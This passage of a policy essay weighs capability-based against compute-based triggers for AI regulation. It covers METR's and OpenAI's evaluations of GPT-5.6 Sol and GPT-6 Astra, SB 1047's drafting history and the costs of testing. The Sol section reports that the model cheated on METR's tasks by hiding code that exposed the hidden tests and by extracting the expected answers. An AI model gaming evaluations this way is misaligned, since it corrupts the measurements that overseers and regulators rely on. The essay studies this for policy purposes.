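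A limit of that kind is easy to apply but a poor guide to changes in capability. If the main training run took 10^26 FLOP, an enhancement using 0.1 per cent as much compute would take 10^23 FLOP, or one three-hundredth of California's limit. Scaffolding and better prompts may require no training at all.

OpenAI's framework calls for testing at several points. It requires tests for every frontier model the company plans to release, and for AI agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones, even if only employees will use them. It also requires new tests after major changes in how people can use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, the company tests an unfinished version.

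Minor updates need new tests only if they produce an unexpectedly large increase in capability. This saves a lot of work, but the company still needs a light routine check to detect such an increase. Changes also continue after release. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and by the end of the month had added an appendix on "dots", agents built on Astra that run continuously. A law would have to specify whether a product like this is a new model, a modification or another use of the old one.

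Testing at several dates seems unavoidable, because a test during development cannot measure later improvements, but waiting until just before release would be too late to prevent an accident during development.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a 24-hour threshold

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A 50 per cent time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It is not how long the model can run.

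Sol cheated too often for METR to get a clear answer. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's interim submissions contained concealed code that revealed the task's hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

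If a law covered every model with a time horizon of 24 hours or more, whether it covered Sol would depend on how the tester scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Covered at 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
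| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Counting an attempt as a failure when the model steals the answer seems fair, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the work. But it might have solved the task properly if cheating had been impossible. Discarding these attempts avoids assuming that the model can or can't do the task, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. Counting them as successes makes little sense if the law is about long software projects. If the law is about hacking, however, finding a way around the test's defences may be the skill that legislators want to measure.

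Legislators could settle which estimate to use by writing one scoring rule into the law, but that wouldn't establish whether Sol was really above 24 hours. The confidence interval around 11.3 hours runs up to 40, and the interval around 71 starts at 13, so 24 hours is inside both. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. Two testers who followed the same scoring rule could therefore get different results.

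METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, placed Sol below even the High level in that category. This evidence was enough for the evaluators to be fairly confident that Sol was below a distant threshold, but it would not have helped them decide between 20 hours and 28.

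METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. It says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator that used such results to decide coverage would need stronger rights to see the data and publish its findings.

### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

Many AI companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable without safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when making safety decisions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen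 similar categories of capability, including weapons development, cyberattacks and acting without human control.

OpenAI's framework, for example, has two levels in each category. A model is High if it would significantly increase an existing risk, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

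OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability level in question. A group of company leaders weighs the scores alongside the soundness of the tests and any other evidence. The group then decides whether the model has reached the level, has not reached it or needs deeper investigation, such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

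OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for proof. Its rules for Critical models also apply to models that it forecasts will reach that level. It took the same cautious approach to Astra in biology, treating the model as High because it passed three of the four relevant tests, while acknowledging that later laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

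Requiring safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability largely avoids the need to prove that the capability is absent. An uncertain developer must then take more care, whereas a rule that requires proof of danger would let it carry on. However, a developer that has tested very little can rule out very little, even about a small model. OpenAI avoids this problem by applying its framework only to models with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold. A law would need a similar filter, and legislators would have to define "plausible".

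Company policies also allow discretion that a law might not. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the framework gives no details of its capability tests and does not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI covers its legal obligations in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which, unlike the *Preparedness Framework*, depends on the compute thresholds set by law.

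### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used this trigger for Astra in August 2026. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on them across many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded | What it did |
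|---|---|---|
| 6 August | After several days of tests, it could not rule out Critical | Prepared to announce the finding |
| 7 August | The same, with testing still under way | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
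| 28 August | No new conclusion announced | Restarted that run under new security rules |
| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold | Announced limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities |
| 3 September | The same | Began the release and published the test results |

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it had run the tests "over the past few days" and reached its first conclusion the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

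According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools once it determined that the model might be Critical, without waiting for a firm answer. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work. The training pause is weaker evidence of the burden of acting on that determination, because OpenAI attributed it partly to the Hugging Face incident.

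OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, described the evidence that had settled the question. It cited the new test built from recent flaws, as well as attacks that Astra had developed against a browser and an operating system. The system card, published two days later, qualified this evidence. The browser that Astra broke into after 29 hours lacked some of the public version's defences. When the experts asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, it succeeded after another 12 hours.

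An outside company, Irregular, got a less clear-cut result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In its browser and operating system tests, OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular reported using isolated environments with no public internet. The targets also differed, so the results do not show which difference mattered.

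Whether Astra met the definition therefore depends partly on judgement. The first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described tests by its own experts in which attacks succeeded against two kinds. Irregular's tests also revealed flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but those targets were not fully hardened. A company can weigh this evidence and choose the cautious answer. If a statute used the same words, a developer that wanted to avoid coverage could argue over "many" and "hardened", and a court would have to decide what they meant.

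The wording of the trigger would also change when the law began to cover a model. A law that applied to models shown to be Critical would have covered Astra from 1 September, two days before its release. If the law instead applied whenever the developer could not rule out that level, it would have covered Astra from 6 August, four weeks before release. Four weeks is enough time to add monitoring and restrict access, but by 6 August OpenAI had chosen Astra's design and data and paid for much of its training.

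## How uncertain coverage affects the decision to train a model

Premise 2 of the objection is that developers cannot predict whether a capability-based law will cover a model they plan to train. Whether this changes their plans depends on what they are unsure about, how likely coverage is and what it would cost them. OpenAI could afford to find out in August that Astra might be Critical. A company with less money, facing a law instead of its own policy, might decide not to train a model because of the risk of such a finding.

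### Rules and standards

Under a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, drivers know before they set out how fast they may go. If the law instead forbids driving at an unreasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the ban on unreasonable speed a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of the choice between them, defines the difference by timing. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards.

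Rules usually take more work to create than standards, because lawmakers have to work out in advance, for example, which speeds are safe on which roads. Standards take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a court would think and the court has to look into each case that reaches it. Lawmakers create a rule once, while people have to interpret a standard every time they act, so a rule has the advantage when many people face the same question. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily work out how it applies to what they plan to do. A well-aimed standard may therefore influence behaviour less than a cruder rule.

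Kaplow separates the question of when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. Lawmakers could set different speed limits for fog, rain and heavy traffic, and drivers would still know the limits in advance. That could answer the usual complaint that rules catch the wrong cases, as when a single speed limit punishes a safe driver on an empty road and permits a dangerous one in fog.

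A capability trigger can be a standard or a rule. A law covering models that "could help cause mass casualties" sets a standard, because an official or a court will decide later how much help counts. A law covering models that score at least 80 per cent on a published test, run with specified tools and prompts, sets a rule, though a complicated one. The developer knows what the rule means but can't be sure before training whether it will apply, because there is no model to test yet.

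| Trigger | Is its meaning clear before training? | Can the developer tell before training whether it applies? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP of training compute | Yes | Yes, unless the plan is very close to the line |
| A set score on a published test | Yes | Only if the forecast is far from the score |
| Performance similar to that of a 10^26 FLOP model | Partly, since someone has to choose the benchmarks | Only if the forecast is far from the line |
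| Ability to help cause mass casualties | Not until officials or courts interpret it | Not reliably, except for very weak models |

Legislators can remove uncertainty about the law by specifying a test, but someone has to design the test and revise it as models improve. Uncertainty about the model remains, but it is only as large as the error in the developer's forecast.

Kaplow's point about frequency also applies, because without an exemption for small models, every developer would have to interpret the capability standard. The cost of interpreting it might be tolerable if only a handful of companies ever had to do so.

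### A worked example

Suppose a firm is considering a model that costs $10 million to train and will earn $14 million. If the law covers the model, compliance costs another $6 million. These figures are invented. Assume also that the firm cannot recover its training costs and can meet its legal duties after training.

If the firm knows in advance whether the law will cover the model, it builds the model only when it won't be covered, because an uncovered model earns $4 million and a covered one loses $2 million.

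Now suppose the firm finds out only after training, and the probability of coverage is p. Its expected profit, in millions of dollars, is:

14 − 10 − 6p = 4 − 6p

The firm's expected profit, in millions of dollars, is 4 − 6p, which is positive when p is below 2/3. If the firm must also pay $1 million to evaluate the model, whatever the result, expected profit falls to 3 − 6p and the firm builds only when p is below 1/2.

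| Probability of coverage | Average profit if coverage is known in advance | Expected profit if the firm trains first | The same, with a $1 million evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

At a probability of 0.6, the cost of the test alone is enough to stop the project. If the test cost $4 million or more and the law still required it, the firm would not build the model even if it were certain the model was harmless.

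Who loses from the uncertainty depends on whether the firm trains the model and whether the law covers it. When p is below 2/3, the firm trains the model. If it turns out to be covered, the firm's owners lose $2 million that they would have kept had they known. Customers gain a model that would otherwise not exist, and the public is still protected because the firm must meet the safety duties. When p is above 2/3, the firm doesn't train the model. If the law would not have covered it, the firm gives up $4 million in profit and customers go without a product that legislators never meant to restrict. In the remaining cases, the firm makes the same decision it would have made had it known.

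The loss from uncertainty is small for most values of p. On average, an uncertain firm does worse than one that knows in advance by $2p million if it trains and $4(1 − p) million if it doesn't. The loss peaks at about $1.33 million when p is 2/3, and is $40,000 when p is 2 per cent.

Once the firm has spent more than $2 million of its training budget, it will finish training even if it learns that the law will cover the model, because the remaining training and compliance costs are less than the $14 million it will earn. Forecasts based on results from a partly trained model may therefore come too late to prevent a loss, though they would still give the firm time to prepare safeguards.

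Much larger compliance costs would change this. If compliance cost $20 million, the firm would abandon a covered model after training and lose the whole $10 million, so it would start training only if p were below 2/7.

### Caution and outside money

The calculation so far weights losses and profits equally. Many firms are more cautious, especially if one failure could close them. Suppose a firm counts each dollar of loss as heavily as two dollars of profit. Without an evaluation cost, it trains only if p is below 1/2, instead of 2/3. With the $1 million evaluation, the firm either makes or loses $3 million, and the limit falls to 1/3.

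A large developer can spread the risk across many models. If it trains 20 such models and the law covers five of them, it earns $60 million on the others and loses $10 million on those five. If the law covers a start-up's only model, the start-up has no profits from other models to offset the loss.

A firm that borrows must also persuade a lender. Suppose it borrows the full $10 million and has no other assets. If the law covers the model, the firm has only $8 million left after compliance, so the lender loses $2 million. To break even on average, the lender must make up that loss when the law does not cover the model. If the probability of coverage is 0.5, the lender needs a repayment of $12 million.

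This doesn't change the break-even point by itself. A lender that estimates the same probability as the firm can still find a workable price if that probability is no higher than 2/3. But the firm may put the probability at 0.4 after running small experiments, while a lender that cannot judge those experiments puts it at 0.7. The lender then needs almost $14.7 million back from a model that will earn only $14 million, so the project fails even though the firm expects it to be profitable. A compute threshold makes such disagreements less likely, because the lender can check the amount of compute in the training plan.

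### Investing under uncertainty

Companies often invest before they know how the law will treat the result. A drug maker pays for years of trials before the US Food and Drug Administration decides whether it may sell the drug. If the drug fails in trials, the company can lose everything it spent on the drug, a far worse loss than the $2 million in the example. AI developers have also trained models on copyrighted text while courts were still deciding whether that was lawful.

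Drug makers face a different kind of uncertainty from AI developers. A drug maker knows from the start that the law requires trials, so it can budget for them even though it doesn't know the outcome. Patents also give it a period of protected sales in which to recover the money it spent on failed drugs. An AI developer near a capability threshold doesn't know whether the duties will apply, and it may have only months before competitors catch up. The drug industry shows that companies can invest under uncertainty, but not that doing so would be cheap for AI developers.

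Under a capability trigger, uncertainty about coverage can also encourage a developer to make its model less dangerous. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the law will cover the firm's model, and the firm could reduce it to 0.2 by spending $1 million to remove dangerous biology material from the training data. Doing so would raise its expected profit from $0.4 million to $1.8 million. This incentive is an advantage over a compute threshold, under which the same work would not change whether the law covered the model.

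Uncertain coverage also rewards less useful behaviour. A developer can lower its chance of coverage by testing badly, and a cautious developer may remove harmless biology data from a model that the rules would not have covered.

Premise 2 is therefore true for developers whose models are likely to end up near the threshold. A developer far below it can be almost sure that the law won't apply, provided the law is clear. The company with the most advanced model can usually assume that its next one will be covered too. It may decide not to train that model because compliance is too expensive, but not because it's unsure whether the law will apply.

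### California's first definition

In 2024, California legislators drafted a bill that would have covered AI models based partly on their expected performance, but they dropped that criterion within months. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, on 7 February. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, before and after training.

The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP, or enough compute that people could reasonably expect the model to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. Performance would be compared using common benchmarks of general performance.

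The performance clause addressed a known weakness of compute thresholds, which is that a fixed number misses more of the models it was meant to include as training methods improve. But the clause also required developers to forecast a model's performance, where a compute threshold alone would have required them only to calculate training compute. Wiener put the largest existing models at only about 10^25 FLOP, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April. A developer planning a run below the compute threshold would therefore have had to compare its own untrained model with another company's model that might not exist yet.

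The clause on similar capabilities also weakened a promise to small companies. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the campaign for the bill, stated that models above 10^26 FLOP, and others with similar capabilities, cost over $100 million to train. That was a fair estimate for models above the compute threshold, but a later developer with better methods might have reached the same performance for much less and still been covered by the law.

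### The determination before training

The early bill also used capability to decide whether a developer was exempt from most of the bill's duties. Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications.

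The bill set a high threshold for hazardous capabilities. They included helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and causing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In either case, the harm had to be significantly harder to cause without the model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, pointed out that testers would find it very hard to judge in advance whether a model's attacks would cause that much damage.

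A planned model also qualified for the exemption if it would perform worse on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that had already qualified, and would have no greater general capability. The comparison model could also be one that the law did not cover and that clearly had no hazardous capabilities. The developer had to predict how its model would rank against another, which is often easier than predicting whether it will have a particular dangerous skill. Once one company had tested a powerful model and found it safe, others could rely on that result for weaker models, but the company with the strongest model could not qualify this way because it had no stronger model to compare it with.

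Developers had to certify their conclusions under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that made an honest mistake could avoid a violation by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and ceasing to operate the model until it complied. This protection did not cover developers that had ignored foreseeable risks or known weaknesses in their tests.

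A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but first had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a detailed safety protocol. After training, the developer had to test the model and could then claim the exemption.

### What opponents objected to

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to both uses of capability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the coalition complained that developers had "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice and predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that the definition was both too broad and too narrow, because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one.

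The coalition's main argument about timing was that the determination put developers in a "catch-22", because they had to establish that a model was safe before training it but could not test it until they had trained it. It concluded that the bill would prevent anyone from training frontier models.

The committee replied that the bill required developers only to determine *whether* they could establish safety in advance. It agreed with the coalition that most could not, but said they would then adopt the precautions and go ahead with training.

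Under this design, a company planning to exceed 10^26 FLOP knew that the duties would apply unless it could show otherwise, so it could budget for them and treat an exemption as a bonus. This default didn't help a firm like the one in the example, which could make a profit only if it escaped the duties, or a developer below 10^26 FLOP that was unsure whether the performance clause applied.

The committee largely agreed with the critics about the wording of that clause. It asked who would decide which benchmarks were the common ones and said the definition lacked clarity. It also worried that so many provisions depended on what was "reasonable". These are complaints about a standard in Kaplow's sense, and better drafting could have answered many of them. A list of benchmarks with a required score on each would have made the definition clear, but developers would still have had to predict their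 models' scores.

Wiener changed the wording gradually. The April version made the determination before training optional and renamed it the "limited duty exemption". The Senate passed the bill on 21 May (Orrick, 2024), and larger changes followed in the Assembly.

### From expected performance to training cost

On 5 June, California legislators removed the performance clause. Under the new text, a model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer would reasonably assess the cost. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, the cost condition was meant to exclude models from small companies.

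The same amendments made the exemption easier to obtain. Developers now had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, rather than exclude the possibility of one. The bill defined reasonable assurance as less than full or practical certainty.

The exemption lasted a few more weeks. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, set out amendments that removed it. Every developer of a covered model would have to take precautions before training and then assess whether the model could cause critical harm before using or releasing it. A model's capability would no longer affect whether the law applied to it, but would still affect what the developer had to do.

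Removing the exemption made the law more predictable but less precise, because a developer with an expensive but demonstrably harmless model could no longer escape the duties. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticised the change for adding cost without improving safety. The committee considered the requirements modest, because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power and mostly required what those models' developers already claimed to do.

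The June amendments also changed which prices the cost assessment used, from those "at the time of training" in the text of 5 June to those at the start of training in the committee's version. A developer could therefore determine whether a model would be covered before spending the money, even if prices changed during a long training run.

Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, noted in July that 10^26 FLOP then cost roughly $100 million. The two conditions therefore set about the same threshold at first, but this would have changed as the price of computing fell. If the price had halved, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost $50 million and fallen outside the law, which would have covered only runs above 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

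| Version | How a newly trained model came under the bill | What capability still decided |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | More than 10^26 FLOP, or enough compute to expect similar performance | Coverage, through expected performance; exemption from most duties |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost above $100 million | Exemption from most duties |
| 18 June, as proposed | The same until 2027, when a state body could change the compute figure | The safeguards a developer needed and whether it could release the model |
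| Final bill | The same as in the June proposal | The same as in the June proposal |

### The fine-tuning rule

Legislators also had to decide when a modified model became a new one. The April text treated any modified copy as a derivative of the original, however much extra training it received. On 5 June they amended it so that a model stopped being a derivative if its fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit was 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

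A limit set as a percentage of the original model's training compute adjusts to the size of the model, but people who fine-tune another company's model may not know how much compute the original used. The June committee proposal replaced the percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which they could compare with their own records. Anyone who reached the limit would take on a developer's duties.

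The final bill added a cost condition of $10 million, according to the text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost about $30 million at the price Foley & Lardner gave for the main training run, so the new condition would have made no difference until computing prices fell by two thirds.

Even with these numerical rules, developers could calculate their compute and costs before they started and still be unsure what the law meant. Read literally, the final definition of a derivative included a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $1 million therefore seems to have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one under that clause. Legislators probably did not intend this, because most fine-tuning is cheap.

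### What remained uncertain in the final bill

The June proposal would have let the Frontier Model Division replace both compute figures from 2027. The final bill gave that power to the state's Government Operations Agency. If the agency did nothing, the original figures would stay in force. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, overlook this power when they write that the final bill could be updated only for inflation. But they explain that such powers worry companies because a large or unexpected change in the definition makes long-term planning difficult. They suggest holding reviews on a fixed timetable and stating the limits of an agency's power in the law. The $100 million condition in SB 1047 was such a limit, because only the legislature could change it beyond the adjustment for inflation.

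Even a company that was sure the law would cover its model had to estimate what compliance would involve. The final bill used a rule to decide coverage but standards to define the duties. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing it. Uncertainty about a model's capability after training therefore still mattered to developers, who could spend over $100 million on a model and then learn that it was too dangerous to release.

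The amendments protected smaller developers from that risk by letting a company with a cheaper training run show from its budget that it was exempt. Under the early bill, the company might have had to forecast its model's performance to find out whether the law applied.

### Governor Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the measures that had made the bill's coverage predictable. He did not complain that developers would be unable to tell whether it covered them. He wrote that the central question was whether to base the threshold on the cost and amount of computing or to evaluate a system's actual risks.

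Newsom preferred an approach based on risk for two main reasons. First, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. Second, the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, without distinguishing uses that involved high-risk settings, critical decisions or sensitive data.

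The industry coalition had made a similar point about small models in the spring. Legislators had since made the definition easier to apply, but had not addressed that criticism. Keeping the performance clause would not have addressed it either, because the clause relied on benchmarks of general performance, and a specialised biology model could score poorly on those while being very good at designing dangerous proteins.

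Newsom's reasons only partly support a capability trigger. His concern about small models favours one, but he was also concerned about sensitive data and critical decisions, which favours rules based on use. He wanted regulation to follow evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but he did not specify what a law should measure. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and the following year he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

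Critics of the veto replied to both reasons. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi argued that restrictions on use come too late if a developer has already built a dangerous system unsafely, because nobody can reliably enforce them on its users. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the veto, defended compute as a way to choose which models to test. It called the bill's early performance clause "a bit of a fudge" but said a fast-moving industry sometimes needed one. It argued that if legislators relied only on measured capabilities, every new model would need expensive tests, and many start-ups would not survive the cost.

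## What it costs to test a model's capabilities

Premise 3 of the objection is that thorough evaluation is expensive. The price depends mostly on how much human work a test needs and how long the model spends on each task. A developer can test a small model on dozens of question sets for less than $100, while a laboratory trial with human participants probably costs several hundred thousand dollars.

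### The evidence behind the original claim

Pistillo and colleagues cite two reports on expense, one from Meta's Open Loop programme and the other from the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Institute's report, *Under the radar?* (2024), is based on interviews with 16 people from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society groups. It concludes that red-teaming is "expensive and time consuming" because it needs human experts, and that this is a big barrier for smaller organisations. Its sources for this are three of the interviewees and the Open Loop report, so the two citations are partly the same evidence.

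Forty companies took part in this phase of the programme between January and April 2024, according to Meta's own description of it, *Generative AI Risk Management*. They included start-ups, large multinationals and firms that sell risk assessments. The phase was meant to test whether risk guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, was clear and workable. Meta develops large models, so it has an interest in how much testing the rules require.

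Other interviewees told the Ada Lovelace Institute that computing and human labour both make evaluations costly. One expert on auditing described a model that was never deployed because nobody could carry out a bias audit on it. Another interviewee said that compulsory evaluations should not be prohibitively expensive. Several described automated tests as convenient and cheaper than human ones. The interviews are reasonable evidence that people in the field find red-teaming expensive, but they don't show how expensive, because the passages on cost contain no prices.

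### What makes up the price

The cost of testing one model has three parts:

Cost per model = F/M + H + n × k × b

- F is the one-time cost of creating the test, and M is the number of models that share it.
- H is the human work that testers must repeat for every model.
- n is the number of tasks, k is the number of attempts at each, and b is the average computing cost of an attempt.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks and costs $500,000 to create. If a model attempts each task five times, at $2 an attempt, the computing costs $1,000. A developer that creates the test alone pays $501,000 in total. If 50 developers split the cost of creating it equally, each pays $11,000, including its own computing. The published prices of benchmarks usually cover only the computing, so they are a poor guide to the cost of testing a capability that has no good test yet.

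| Method | Paid once for the method | Paid again for each model | Grows with computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Writing and checking questions | A little staff time | Every question the model answers |
| Agent benchmark | Building tasks and software environments | Setting up the agent and reading its records | Every attempt, which may last for hours |
| Human baseline | Paying skilled people to do the tasks | Nothing, until the tasks change | Very little |
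| Expert red-teaming | Deciding which threats to test | The experts' time | Use of the model during the sessions |
| Human trial | Designing the tasks and scoring rules | Participants, supervisors and materials | Use of the model by participants |
| Independent audit | Writing the criteria | The auditors' time | Any tests the auditors run again |

### Automated benchmarks

Anyone with access to the model, including the developer's own engineers, can run an automated benchmark. Software submits the questions and scores the answers, so the test usually needs little human attention.

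Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for many benchmarks, including HELM, a collection of 42 kinds of test that Stanford researchers released in 2022. Running HELM on one commercial model cost between $85 and $10,926 in usage fees. Open models needed 540 to 4,200 hours of chip time. Testing all 30 models cost roughly $100,000, an average of about $3,300 each.

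Much of that spending turned out unnecessary. Researchers later cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another team replaced the 14,000 questions of MMLU with 100 carefully chosen ones and got scores within about 2 per cent of those from the full test. That is accurate enough for any model whose score is well away from a threshold.

Costs rise if a developer has to test many unfinished versions of a model. Pythia is a family of 16 small models, with 154 versions of each saved so that researchers could study how abilities develop during training. For small models, testing all 2,464 versions can use more computing power than the main training run. A law that required a single test before release would avoid most of this cost.

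So premise 3 is false for general knowledge and simple reasoning. But a cheap test can be inconclusive. OpenAI's 60-question biology test for Astra would have cost little to run, but the result depended on how the company counted refusals.

### Agent benchmarks

An agent benchmark gives the model tools and a longer task, such as fixing a bug in a program or finding information across several websites. Each attempt may use hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the model's developer charges for all of them.

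The best public cost figures come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web use, science and customer service. The agents' 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that spending on eight of these benchmarks had reached about $46,000 for 242 runs, and that testing one agent on all eight cost a median of roughly $800.

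Staff time was once a large part of the cost. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and running it one task at a time could take several more weeks. Kapoor and colleagues built shared software that cut set-up to hours and ran tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once. They still had to discard results they had paid for, because one of their agents had seen answers to the test.

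Costs vary far more between tests than these averages suggest. Hugging Face gives the following costs for one evaluation, some as ranges across different models and agent software.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles requests from airline customers | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 faults in real software | $4 to $1,600 |
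| GAIA | Answers questions that need web searches and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers from scratch | About $9,500 |

The last two are expensive because they require the model to train other models or run experiments. In PaperBench, running an agent on one paper costs about $400, and grading the result with another model costs a further $66. Researchers can cut the cost of ordinary agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5, a much smaller saving than for question sets. No general method exists for shortening tests in which the agent trains a model.

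Spending more does not guarantee better elicitation. On the GAIA benchmark, one agent cost $2,828 to run and answered 28.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues also found that in most of their comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer made it less accurate. A regulator could not tell from spending alone whether the developer had tested its model well.

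Most of these prices are for a single run, and a single run can mislead. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent that succeeded on 60 per cent of tasks in one run succeeded on only 25 per cent when it had to get each task right eight times in a row. Running everything eight times would raise the $40,000 bill to $320,000 and the price of PaperBench to $76,000 per model. Someone worried about misuse would also want the reruns, but to see whether the model ever succeeds, since one success in eight attempts might be enough to cause harm.

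The benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues ran do not cover hacking or help with weapons. Their prices are the cost of running existing agent tests, and a test of a dangerous capability may need much longer attempts, like Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser.

### Human baselines

A model's score means little to a legislator who doesn't know how well people do on the same tasks. So METR, the research group that tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, pays professionals to do the tasks it later gives to models.

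*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the method. People with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity worked in the same computer environment that the AI agents used. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid them bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. Of about 460 attempts on HCAST, its main set of tasks, METR used 286 successful ones. It excluded the rest because they failed, had problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, or were on tasks the study left out.

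If we assume that the attempts lasted three hours on average and that each hour cost $100, METR would have spent $138,000, or about $480 for each result it used. Longer tasks cost more. To support a legal threshold of 24 hours, like the one in the example about Sol, a tester might want 30 tasks of about that length, with three people attempting each. At $100 an hour, that would cost $216,000.

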